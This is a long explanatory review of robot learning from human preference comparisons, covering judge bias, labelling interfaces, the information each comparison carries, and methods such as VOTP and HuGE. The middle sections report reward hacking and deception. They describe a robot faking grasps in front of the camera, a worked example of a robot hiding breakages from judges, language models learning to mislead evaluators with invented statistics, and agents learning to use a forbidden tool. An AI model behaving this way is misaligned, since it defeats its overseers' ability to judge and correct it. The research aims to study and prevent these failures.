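Assuming perfection hurt the two clumsiest programs, which learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off. The harm was modest, though, and at 30% the margins of error just overlap. At 10%, assuming perfection worked better than knowing the truth. The opposite mistake did more harm. When the program was flawless but the labeller assumed random moves, the score fell from 7.92 to between 1.71 and 3.49. Dandekar and colleagues conclude that judges often shouldn't assume an optimal robot. That is fair for the clumsy ones, but judging from their results, underestimating a good robot can do more harm.

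They then checked whether people's beliefs affect their answers at all. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. The cars in each pair drove legally along the same route for the same length of time, one faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched nothing. The final analysis covered 46 people per group and included only the answers they said they were extremely confident in.

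People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you paired each person who saw the crash with each person who saw the safe drive, the share of pairs in which the crash viewer was more cautious would exceed the share in which they were less cautious by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the result depends on comparing the crash group with the safe-drive group.

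The same thing could happen with a robot at a sink whose gripper reaches over a stack of glasses to save time. Judges who saw it drop a plate that morning may prefer a longer path around the glasses, and if they all saw it happen, their answers will all share that bias.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling judges about the robot's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. They didn't test whether either measure leads to a better robot. The driving study shows that a video can shift people's answers, which helps only if the video gives an accurate impression. Seeing the latest behaviour might also lead judges to underestimate the robot, because they need to know what it will be able to do after training, and a robot in its first week is much clumsier than it will be later. Underestimating the robot was the more harmful error in the simulation.

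### Features that do not stand out

Judges make a simpler error when they overlook information on the screen. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) began with a study of 12 people, most of whom knew little about robotics. Each compared 36 pairs of clips of a simulated arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin, using an interface modelled on the one from 2017. They then watched a recording of their own screen and explained what they had been thinking.

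One participant discovered that he had missed a can bumping against the table. Another at first treated a knocked-over can as a serious fault because he assumed the robot couldn't pick it up again. He changed his priorities when he saw the robot do it. His early and late answers therefore followed different standards, and a reward model would have had to fit both. Several people didn't know what counted as a long path for the gripper until they had seen many of them. Boredom made these problems worse, and one participant called the work "incredibly tedious".

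Lyu and colleagues used these findings to build an interface with buttons that jump to key moments, such as a collision, the pick-up or the release. For each clip, a chart shows the feature furthest from the average and how unusual it is. The program starts with pairs that differ widely, so that judges see the range of behaviour early, then moves on to harder ones. After every ten or so pairs, it repeats an old one. It shows an encouraging message if the judge gives the same answer and suggests a break if the answer changes.

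The researchers compared this interface with a plain one, with 21 people using each. Everyone judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats.

| | Plain interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| "I may overlook some important details" (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in own answers (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.3 |

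The gain in consistency is statistically significant, but it is only one more matching answer in ten repeats and took 39% more time. The differences in the last two rows are not significant, so people who answered less consistently felt about as sure as the others. In interviews afterwards, though, many users of the plain interface admitted they had missed things. Nobody had missed collisions, but 8 of the 21 had ignored the angle between the gripper and the can, and 7 had ignored where the gripper held it. Even more had ignored contact force and power use, which the video doesn't show. If a third of judges ignore the grip and the rest consider it only occasionally, even the majority answer will reflect little about the grip.

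Consistency is a limited measure of quality, since a judge who always ignores the grip is perfectly consistent. The new interface could also have raised consistency by giving people something fixed to go by. It highlights whatever is statistically unusual, which needn't matter. A plate lifted ten centimetres higher than average may be just as clean and safe. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the answers, so nobody knows whether the extra time would have produced a better robot than 39% more comparisons on the plain interface. They also tested all the features together, so the result doesn't show which ones a kitchen should copy.

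### Changing how people answer

In their 2026 study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried changing people's answers to suit the formula, whereas Knox and colleagues had adapted the formula to people. They used the van game. For each method, they steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, while a control group got no steering.

The most direct method was to display the partial return or the regret beside each clip, without telling people to use it. This needs a known scoring rule, so it can't work at a real sink. The next method taught people to work out the number themselves, in plain terms such as "score so far", and gave them feedback as they practised on pairs. In a variant, people took the lesson in the van game and then judged clips from a space game with different scores. The simplest method changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do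 you prefer?", and the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of answers that matched the rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

| Method | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Lesson, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
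| Lesson, different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

People moved easily towards partial return, even when only the question was reworded. Regret was harder to teach, partly because people were already closer to it. The lesson on regret made no difference in the different game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame fatigue, because people in this group found it harder to stay focused and felt less able to work out the number. Rewording the question didn't help with regret either, and in a version of the game that involved chance, rewording had no significant effect on how many answers matched the intended rule.

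These effects come from small groups, with nine or ten people each in every row but the first, and the significance tests count each group's hundreds of answers separately. The researchers also dropped everyone who failed a test of understanding or attention, which removed 33 of 60 people from the wording experiment and 19 of 49 from the lesson in the same game. The figures therefore describe only the non-experts who understood the game's scoring.

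Better-fitting answers usually produced better policies. The exception was the partial-return lesson in the same game, where training with the matching formula gave comparatively poor results. The floating zero point is the likely cause, because few clips showed the van finishing early. The results improved when the researchers added 50 synthetic comparisons between a van that had reached its destination and one that was still driving.

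Christiano and colleagues had already used a question similar to the reworded one. They told people to pick the clip in which "better things happen", which also points people towards partial return. They didn't test what effect this instruction had.

### Correcting judges or fitting them to the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they don't try to change what people want, only how they express it. The lesson on partial return makes that distinction somewhat harder to maintain. After the lessons, the researchers asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return, so many of the people taught partial return were evidently giving answers they didn't believe in.

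There is still a case for asking people to judge by partial return. In the plate example, a judge trained to do this picks clip A, the badly loaded rack, because it has more plates in it so far. That choice can be useful even though it looks wrong, because the reinforcement-learning algorithm takes later consequences into account itself. If it has correct scores for each racked plate, it can find through practice that leaning plates badly leaves less room for the rest. A judge who has already allowed for this is doing part of the algorithm's work, in a form that the formula isn't designed to handle.

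The case for teaching people to judge by partial return, the "score so far", is weaker for real dishwashing than for the van game, where everyone learned the points for each event before judging anything. A dishwashing worker has no such list and so can't work out a score. The worker can still notice that a rack is going to be a mess, but the lesson on partial return teaches people to leave such predictions out of their judgements.

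So it seems better to ask people the natural question and fit the regret formula to their answers, or to show complete attempts where time allows. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that regret requires the judge to recognise good decisions, which people with less expertise in the task will do less reliably.

Pointing out a missed collision corrects a judge on a matter of fact, and so does telling judges how often the robot drops things, provided the figure is accurate. But when judges are given a rule about what to prefer, they may seem to have been corrected when they are only conforming, and a higher match with the formula can't distinguish the two. The survey question that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used takes almost no effort to add to any labelling job. If judges follow a rule and then report that they often disagreed with it, the rule probably needs to be reconsidered.

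## What if the video does not show what matters?

A judge who watches closely and understands the robot can still pick the worse clip, because the video may not show the difference that matters. A plate that looks spotless can carry detergent or bacteria. Two grips can look identical even though one is tight enough to crack a glass. A chip from a knock against the tap may go unnoticed until a waiter lifts the glass hours later. Teaching judges to look harder can help only with problems the video shows, such as a visible collision.

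Christiano and colleagues could drop the penalty for large motor forces from their simulated robots' tasks. That wouldn't work in a real kitchen, where a glass breaks under too much pressure whether or not the task includes a penalty for it.

Training can even reward force that the judges cannot see. The reward model for those robots received the motor commands, while the judges saw only the video. If a tight grip lets a dishwashing robot move faster, and judges keep choosing the faster clips, the reward model may give high scores to the tight grip itself because it appears in the winning clips.

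### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's 2017 post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers report that they solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. They don't say how often judges had mistaken this for a real grasp.

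It is tempting to say that the robot cheated, but the ordinary training loop can produce this behaviour without any intention to deceive. The likely sequence is:

1. The untrained policy moves the hand at random. In a few clips, the hand happens to stop in front of the object. It closes around the object far less often, because that takes the right position, angle and timing all at once.
2. A judge compares one of these clips with a clip of the hand waving in empty space, and reasonably picks the one that looks like a grasp.
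3. The reward model changes its scores to fit the answer. In the winning clips the hand is on the line between the camera and the object, so that position gets a higher score.
4. The reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores, and the hand stops in front of the object more often.
5. The next clips contain more false grasps. Judges now choose among them, and prefer the most convincing ones.

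Nothing in this loop teaches the robot to replace false grasps with real ones. If a real grasp does occur, it looks no better than a convincing false one, so the judge calls a tie or picks either. Sending judges the pairs on which several reward models disagree may not help, because the models have all learned from the same mistaken answers and will probably all give the false grasp a high score.

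### Trusting judges and suspicious judges

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what training does when the judge sees only part of what happened. In their model, the judge forms a belief about the rest and tends to prefer the clip with the higher expected total reward under that belief. Standard training treats the answers as if the judge had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore favours the policy with the highest average total reward as estimated by the judge, which may not be the policy with the highest average true total reward.

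The two quantities differ by the judge's errors:

$$G_{\text{obs}} = G + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

Here $E^{+}$ is how much the judge overestimates the sequence, and $E^{-}$ is how much the judge underestimates it. Suppose training finds a policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse. On average, the judge must overestimate this policy more than they overestimate the best one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, in which the robot gives up some real value to make a better impression. Their proof assumes that the same events always produce the same picture. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the judge's beliefs, and their definition doesn't require any intention.

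Their own examples involve a program that installs software and can suppress error messages. Here is a version for the sink, with invented figures. A clumsy robot washes a delicate glass successfully three times in ten and breaks it otherwise. It earns 10 points for a clean glass in the rack and loses 5 for a broken one. The robot can also wash the glass behind a stack of plates, where a break doesn't show. It loses 6 points for a break there, because somebody may reach into the shards. It scores 0 if it leaves the glass alone.

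The camera doesn't show the unwashed glasses, so when a clip shows neither a clean glass nor shards, the judge can't tell whether the robot left the glass alone or broke it out of sight. A trusting judge puts the chance of a hidden break at 10%, and a suspicious judge puts it at 90%.

| What the robot does | True average | As the trusting judge sees it | As the suspicious judge sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
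| Leaves the glass alone | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Washes it in full view | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Washes it behind the plates | −1.2 | 2.6 | −0.8 |

The 2.6 is the average value of a clip. Three clips in ten show a clean glass and are worth 10 each. The other seven show nothing, and the trusting judge values each at 10% of −6, or −0.6.

This robot should leave the glass alone. Under the trusting judge, it instead learns to wash glasses behind the plates, the worst of the three options, because the judge does not penalise most of the breaks. This is an example of deceptive inflation. Under the suspicious judge, leaving the glass alone looks terrible, so the robot learns overjustification, washing the glass in full view to avoid suspicion even though it breaks seven glasses in ten.

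No level of suspicion gives the right result in this example. The robot washes behind the plates until the judge's suspicion reaches five in six, and in full view after that, so telling judges to be more sceptical would replace one fault with the other. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the judge knows exactly how the robot behaves and reasons perfectly about it, but they call this unrealistic.

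In tests of the theory on tiny tasks with a synthetic labeller, the program's behaviour switched almost exactly where the algebra predicted. This confirms the mathematics, but it can't show how often real judges reward the wrong thing.

### Evidence from text and code

Some evidence about real people comes from research on language models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check the human judges as well as the models.

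The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a reward model fitted either to people's judgements of similar arguments or to general preferences from a public chatbot site. For each task, they sampled 250 questions and had people judge the model's output from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The judges were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew the programming language well. They had three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

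| | Answers, trained on judgements of arguments | Answers, trained on general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of outputs people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' outputs after the models were trained, although accuracy had barely improved. The judges put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on answers both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and ran slightly more tests. But the trained models were better at arguing for wrong answers, sometimes with invented statistics. Their programs were also harder to read, so judges relied on a handful of tests, which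 the faulty programs often passed.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using rewards based on actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

These were small models by today's standards, and the reward in the programming experiment didn't come from human judgements. A program earned it by passing the two simplest tests, which the researchers chose because their judges tended to write simple tests themselves. The comparison with dishwashing is also loose. Wen's judges could read the passage and run the code but lacked the time to check everything, while a judge watching a dishwashing clip can't find bacteria in it even with unlimited time. But a language model has many more ways to seem right than a robot arm does.

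Given this result, rising approval doesn't prove that a kitchen robot's work is improving. A manager who checks the robot by watching the same kind of video that trained it will miss what the judges missed.

### Showing the judge more

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the gripper failure to the single camera angle. A second camera at the side would probably have exposed the trick, since a hand can't easily block both views. Cameras above and behind the rack would show glasses breaking behind the plates. But somebody has to guess in advance where the blind spots are, whereas OpenAI's white lines fixed a trick the researchers had already noticed. Extra cameras also give the judge more to watch, and they still can't show bacteria.

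Sensor readings work better for force. A gauge in the gripper could drive a coloured bar beside the clip, if someone has worked out which levels are dangerous. A dishwashing worker knows how a safe grip feels, but probably not what it measures in newtons. It may be simpler to set a maximum force that the gripper can't exceed, without involving the judge. A single limit on force is fairly easy to write, even though a formula for good dishwashing as a whole is very hard.

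Longer clips show consequences that appear soon, such as a badly balanced glass falling a minute later. They also take longer to judge, and a film of detergent may not show up in a video of any length.

Researchers can also change the training instead of the video. Lang and colleagues tested a training formula that accounts for the judge's limited view and likely assumptions. Standard training found the best behaviour in none of their four test cases, while the corrected version found it in three, although they attributed one of those to luck. In the fourth, the judge's answers didn't contain enough information. The glass example has the same problem, because a clean glass in the rack looks the same wherever the robot washed it, so comparisons can't reveal whether the judge would mind it being washed behind the plates. The method also requires information about what each judge assumes happened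 out of view, which is hard to provide in a kitchen with several judges.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler approach for cases where the reward model is no better than the judge at interpreting what is visible. The reward model receives only what the judge saw while it is trained on the comparisons, so it can't give a high score to a tight grip that no judge could see.

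### Checking the dishes

The most direct remedy is to examine the dishes. A kitchen could swab some plates for bacteria, test others for detergent, and count chipped and broken glasses at the end of each shift. Judges could see these results before they answer, or the program could use them as a separate reward.

Some evidence suggests that it helps to judge after the consequences are known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots with a language model playing the customer. One chatbot learned from verdicts the customer gave straight after the conversation, and the other from verdicts given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. In a study with 200 people, the finished chatbots got almost the same ratings at first, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether the product had the feature they needed, the first chatbot's average fell to 2.65,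 while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

Shopping advice is very different from washing plates, and the feedback used in training was simulated. A kitchen has the advantage that someone can swab a real plate instead of simulating the result.

A swab gives one result per plate and doesn't show which movement left the dirt. Swabbing also takes time and money, so a kitchen would probably test only a sample of plates. The kitchen should choose them at random, or the robot may learn to be careful only with the plates that get tested.

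Counting breakages takes little effort, but it is slow to reveal a problem when breakages are rare. If a robot breaks one glass in 200, it has a $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%, chance of getting through 100 glasses without a break, so one short shift without a break is weak evidence that it handles glasses safely. It would have to wash about 600 glasses before the chance of at least one break reached 95%. A force limit or a judge who notices rough handling can give a warning much earlier.

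Checking only the result also misses something, which is how the robot got there. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained software agents to answer questions and rewarded them for the final result. The agents had access to a forbidden tool that gave the correct answers. They used it on fewer than 1% of questions before training and on nearly all afterwards. A dishwashing robot trained only on bacterial swabs might similarly learn to soak every plate in bleach. The swabs would come back clean, but anyone watching the video would see the robot using bleach.

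## How many comparisons does a robot need?

Published counts range from 5 to 5,500 comparisons. Much of the difference comes from what training starts with. In 2017 the policy and the reward model both started out random. Recent work on real arms usually starts with demonstrations, and often also with a vision network that other researchers have trained on a large collection of images or videos. For example, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used 20 human rankings to adjust policies that could already pick up a bag of crisps, a cup or a fork.

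| Source | Task | What the judge saw | Judges | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Eight simulated robots | Clips of 1–2 seconds | Mostly contractors | 700 per task | Close to training on the true score |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Seven Atari games | Clips of 1–2 seconds | Contractors | 5,500 per game | Clear progress on most games, failure on Qbert |
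| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated backflip | Clips of 1–2 seconds | Researchers | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, 2023 | Simulated kitchen | Two still images | 109 volunteers | 2,678 | Better than with synthetic answers |
| *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, 2023 | Real arm moving socks | Two still images | One person | About 130, plus 5 demonstrations | Learned the task |
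| *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, 2023 | Real arm drawing a letter U | Two still images | One person | 150, plus 5 demonstrations | Learned the task |
| Balsells and colleagues, 2023 | Real arm pushing a bowl | Two situations | 22 crowd workers | 200, plus about 10 demonstrations | Learned the task |
| Tian and colleagues, 2024 | Three tasks on a real arm | Videos | People ranking videos | 20 rankings, plus a trained policy | A fifth of the usual human data |
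| Luu and colleagues, 2026 | Real arm lifting a banana | Video clips | One person | 5, plus 40–50 demonstrations | 8 successes in 10 attempts |
| Luu and colleagues, 2026 | Real arm opening a drawer | Video clips | One person | 10, plus 50 demonstrations | 7 successes in 10 attempts |

Most of these figures show how many answers the researchers chose to collect, which may be more than the robot needed. None of the tasks is as long or as varied as washing up.

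The Atari games probably needed more comparisons than the simulated robots partly because the reward model had to work from screen images, whereas for the simulated robots it received measurements such as positions and speeds. A kitchen robot with cameras also has to work from images, which is why several of the methods below try to make better use of them.

### At most one bit per answer

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two clips therefore carries at most one bit, as Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. The 700 comparisons for a simulated robot hold no more information than 88 characters of plain text. That was enough because the comparisons only had to convey what counts as good, and the robot learned how to move its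 legs by practising.

Most answers carry less than a bit. If the reward model already gives one clip a probability $p$ of winning, the expected information in the answer is at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the reward model gives one option a probability $p$ of being preferred, the judge's answer carries 1 bit of information on average when $p$ is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 99%. So once the reward model reliably scores a racked plate above a smashed one, asking the judge about another such pair is almost a waste of time.

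Mistakes also reduce the information in each answer. If a judge answers wrongly with probability $e$, whichever clip is better, each answer carries at most $1 - H(e)$ bits. This limit is 0.53 bits for a judge who is right 90% of the time and 0.19 bits for one who is right 75% of the time. The second judge would have to give more than five answers to match one from a judge who makes no mistakes.

Near-identical clips are also a bad choice. If the reward model's sums for two rinses differ by 0.1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better one a 52.5% chance of being chosen, so the person's answer is nearly a coin toss. The answer is hard to predict, but the robot learns very little about plates from it. The most useful pairs are easy for a person to judge but hard for the reward model to predict.

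### How long should a clip be?

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. On the simulated robots, single frames gave so little information that matching the results with them would have taken significantly more comparisons.

The time each comparison takes also matters, and it depends on the length of the clips. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The team tried to pick the shortest length at which this proportional growth held, and the contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to judge an average pair.

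An invented example shows why medium-length clips can be best. Suppose a judge needs 2 seconds to get oriented and then watches both clips once, and that a clip four times as long is twice as useful.

| Clip length | Time per comparison | Usefulness per comparison | Usefulness per minute of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 0.32 | 8.6 |
| 1 second | 4 seconds | 1 | 15 |
| 4 seconds | 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
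| 16 seconds | 34 seconds | 4 | 7.1 |

Under these assumptions, one-second clips use the judge's time best, but the best length depends on the task. In one second at a sink, a viewer might see half a stroke of the sponge, which is enough to judge whether the gripper is holding the plate but not whether the rinse came after the soap. Complete attempts show the order of events but give the reward model very few answers per hour. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, the 2026 paper by Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, partly makes up for this by asking for a separate choice on each criterion. A person who compares two attempts on speed, care and hygiene can supply up to three bits instead of one.

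### Choosing which pairs to ask about

In 2017, asking about the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most did not reliably reduce the number of comparisons needed. Christiano and colleagues tested this method against choosing pairs at random, averaging five runs for each simulated robot, and random pairs worked better on some tasks.

The test used a synthetic labeller, so confused judges can't explain the result. One possible explanation is that the reward models disagree most about strange clips. If the gripper once throws a sponge at the ceiling, the models may give that clip very different scores, but settling the disagreement does little to improve ordinary washing. The researchers say the program would ideally choose questions by how useful each answer is expected to be, but they left that for later work.

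How often the program asks questions also affects how many answers it needs. In a simulated navigation task, *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* varied the gap between rounds of questions from 1 attempt to 500. Asking less often reduced the number of answers needed but made the robot practise for longer. That makes sense in a simulator, where practice is easy to run. On a real arm, according to the paper, practice time will probably be the bottleneck, so asking more often may be better.

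### Remarks and corrections

A robot also needs fewer answers if each one gives it more information. Someone who types "keep further from the pan" tells the program which feature of the movement matters and which way to change it. A remark chosen from eight equally likely ones would carry three bits of information.

Yang and colleagues built a system that learns from typed remarks of this kind. They collected 321 recordings of a real arm taking a spoon from a hook near a pan. They took pairs of recordings that differed in speed, distance from the pan or success, and matched them with sentences describing the difference. They then trained networks on this data to turn recordings and sentences into lists of numbers. Adding the numbers for "move faster" to those for a recording should give roughly the numbers for a faster version of it.

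When a user watches a clip and types a remark, the program calculates the numbers for an imaginary clip with the improvement the user asked for. It then trains the reward model on two kinds of comparison. The first ranks the imaginary clip above the real one, because the user asked for the change. The second ranks it above clips improved in other ways, because the user chose this remark over others they could have made.

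Ten people tried both methods, giving 20 answers with each. Their survey ratings were 23.9% higher on average for remarks than for comparisons. Each remark also took 11.3% less time than a comparison, including the typing, partly because people had only one clip to watch. Nine of the ten were satisfied with the time efficiency of remarks, but only one was satisfied with that of comparisons. For convenience, eight were satisfied with comparisons and six with remarks.

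These savings depend on the earlier work of collecting and describing recordings. The system can't properly use a remark about an object that wasn't in the recordings, so a worker who typed "watch the chipped glass" might see no improvement. The robot also only had to choose the best of a fixed set of recorded movements, which is much easier than training a policy.

A person can also correct the robot by hand. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), Jain, Wojcik and colleagues asked five people from outside the project to teach Baxter, an assembly-line robot, ten supermarket-checkout tasks with objects such as egg cartons and knives. The program ranked its possible movements, and the person could either click on the first one that was better than its top choice or push the arm itself to a better position at one point along the path.

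On average, people were satisfied after about three clicks and two pushes per task, which took 5.5 minutes. They relied more on pushing as the tasks got harder. A push identifies the point where the movement went wrong and shows a better position, so it carries far more than one bit of information. The person only has to improve on what the robot proposed, rather than demonstrate the whole task.

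The counts are low mainly because the researchers had already chosen what the program should consider. They labelled objects as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic, and wrote formulas for features such as tilt, jerkiness and distance from nearby surfaces. The five users' feedback only had to set the weights on these features. The same approach could suit a kitchen, where a programmer would list what might matter and a worker would show how much each item matters. It would fail if the programmer left out something important, such as whether the grease has come off.

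### Starting from other tasks

Jain and colleagues also tested whether feedback on one task helps with another. On new tasks, a program already trained on similar ones ranked movements better from the start than an untrained program. The untrained one caught up as it received more feedback, so the earlier training reduced the number of answers needed early on but did not improve the final result. Changing both the object and its surroundings made the transfer harder than changing only one.

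Hejna and Sadigh's *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) applies the same idea to neural networks. It trains the reward model on earlier tasks so that a new task needs only a few comparisons. A reward model trained on washing plates might need only a few more comparisons for bowls. It would probably need more for wine glasses, because a grip that suits a plate could snap the stem.

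RAPL, a method by Tian and colleagues, starts from a vision network trained on general images. In ordinary training, a reward model has to learn from human comparisons both which parts of an image matter and how to score them. RAPL uses the comparisons only to learn which parts matter.

A person ranks three videos. The program then adjusts the vision network until it produces similar numbers for videos the person values similarly and very different numbers for videos they value differently. One user wanted the robot to hold a bag of crisps by its edges to avoid crushing them. After the adjustment, the gripper's position on the bag should affect the numbers much more than the colour of the table does.

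The program then scores a new attempt by how closely its frames match those of behaviour the person likes. It pairs the frames using optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching the items in two collections. Here, the method makes the total difference between paired frames, as measured by the adjusted network, as small as possible.

For the real arm, the researchers used this score to rank many more attempts automatically, then trained the policy on those rankings. They report needing five times less human data, which matters because collecting 200 rankings for a single task had taken them about a day. However, ranking three videos gives three pairwise comparisons, so 20 rankings may provide more information than 20 comparisons of two videos. RAPL also adjusts a policy that can already do the task, so it could teach a robot to hold a glass by its base only if the robot could already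 pick up the glass.

### Five comparisons for a banana

The lowest counts in the table come from VOTP, a method developed at KAIST, a South Korean university. VOTP takes a few human comparisons and infers thousands more by looking for similar clips. According to KAIST's announcement, *Age of Robots Making Human-Like Judgments* (2026), ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, chose the VOTP paper for one of 168 oral presentations out of 23,918 submissions.

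Luu and colleagues use a video network trained on a large collection of clips of people doing everyday activities. It turns each clip of the robot into a list of numbers, and optimal transport then matches new clips to the ones a person has compared. Suppose the person preferred clip G, a firm grasp, to clip B, where the object slips. The program wants to know which of two new clips, X and Y, the person would prefer. It has a total weight of 1 to share among the four possible matches, with half going to each clip. An invented result might be:

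| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| G (preferred) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B (not preferred) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

X mostly matches the firm grasp and Y mostly matches the slip. The program multiplies the weights that support "X is better" (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) and subtracts the product of those that support "Y is better" (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). It divides the difference, 0.15, by the largest possible value, 0.25, to get a score of 0.6. With more human comparisons, it combines all their results.

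The program keeps an inferred comparison only if its score is high enough. The threshold for the simulated arm was between 0.35 and 0.45, so the program would keep this one. If the weights had been 0.3 and 0.2, the score would have been 0.2, and the program would have left it out. The reward model then trains on the human and inferred comparisons together.

In simulation, the team started with 10 comparisons per task, which came from a synthetic labeller for all but one task. The table shows averages over four tasks of each kind.

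| | 10 comparisons alone | 10 plus inferred ones | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and hopping (score) | 65.3 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Arm tasks (success rate) | 31.0% | 67.6% | 71.0% |

Without inferred comparisons, matching the true score took roughly 50 to 100 answers for walking and hopping and about 1,000 for the arm. On one arm task, opening a door, VOTP beat the true score with 10 answers, about a hundredth as many, but it didn't reach the true score with 10 on every task. KAIST describes the method as replacing "thousands to tens of thousands" of human evaluations, but in the paper's tests, training without inferred comparisons usually took fewer than that. A rival method that arranges the answers into a ranked list, with no video network, also reached 64.0% on the arm tasks from the same 10 comparisons.

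The real-arm test was small. With 5 comparisons and 2,000 unlabelled pairs, the arm lifted the banana in 8 of 10 attempts, against 5 of 10 when it learned from the 5 comparisons alone. If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. With 10 comparisons and 3,000 unlabelled pairs, the arm succeeded at the drawer task 7 times, against 5 with the comparisons alone.

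The robot also started with 40 to 50 recordings of somebody steering the arm, about half of them successful, so it never had to discover how to do either task. The comparisons only had to help the program tell the good recordings from the bad, and the policy then learned from those recordings without further practice. This avoids the robot wandering into situations nobody has judged. But a person must first steer the arm through the job, which may be difficult even for a worker who is good at washing up.

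With only five answers, one mistake affects a fifth of the human data, and the program may copy it to hundreds of similar pairs. It would also spread errors about things the video doesn't show. If the judge preferred a clip of a plate that only looked clean, the inferred comparisons would favour other plates that only look clean. Luu and colleagues also warn that biases in the video network may carry over into the reward model, and recommend careful checks before using the method where safety matters.

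### Crowd answers that only guide exploration

In HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), the method of *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, people's answers only influence where the robot explores, as in the bowl-pushing experiment. The goal is set at the start, for example as a picture of the finished result.

HuGE repeats four steps:

1. A person sees two situations the robot has reached and picks the one nearer the goal, or clicks "I don't know". A network called the goal selector learns to estimate distances to the goal from these answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
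2. The program picks a situation the robot has already reached, favouring those the goal selector places near the goal.
3. The robot returns to that situation and makes random movements from there, which sometimes take it somewhere new.
4. The policy trains on the recordings. If the robot was trying to rack a plate but left it on the draining board, the recording is still a correct example of how to put a plate on the draining board. The policy learns to reach many different situations this way, and eventually the goal.

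The chance of picking a situation in the second step is proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$, where $d$ is its estimated distance from the goal and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the estimate affects the choice. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the estimated distances are 3 for a plate on the counter, 2 for a plate in the sink and 1 for a plate beside the rack. The robot will explore from the counter 9% of the time, from the sink 24% and from beside the rack 67%. If wrong answers swap the distances for the counter and the rack, the robot will still explore from beside the rack, but only 9% of the time, about a seventh as often.

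Wrong answers add practice time but don't change the goal. When the researchers added large amounts of noise to synthetic answers, the robot took longer but still learned the task. The extra time could be a serious problem on a real arm, though. The researchers also found that exploring without human guidance was far less effective on the harder tasks, so a crowd that was wrong often enough could make learning impractically slow.

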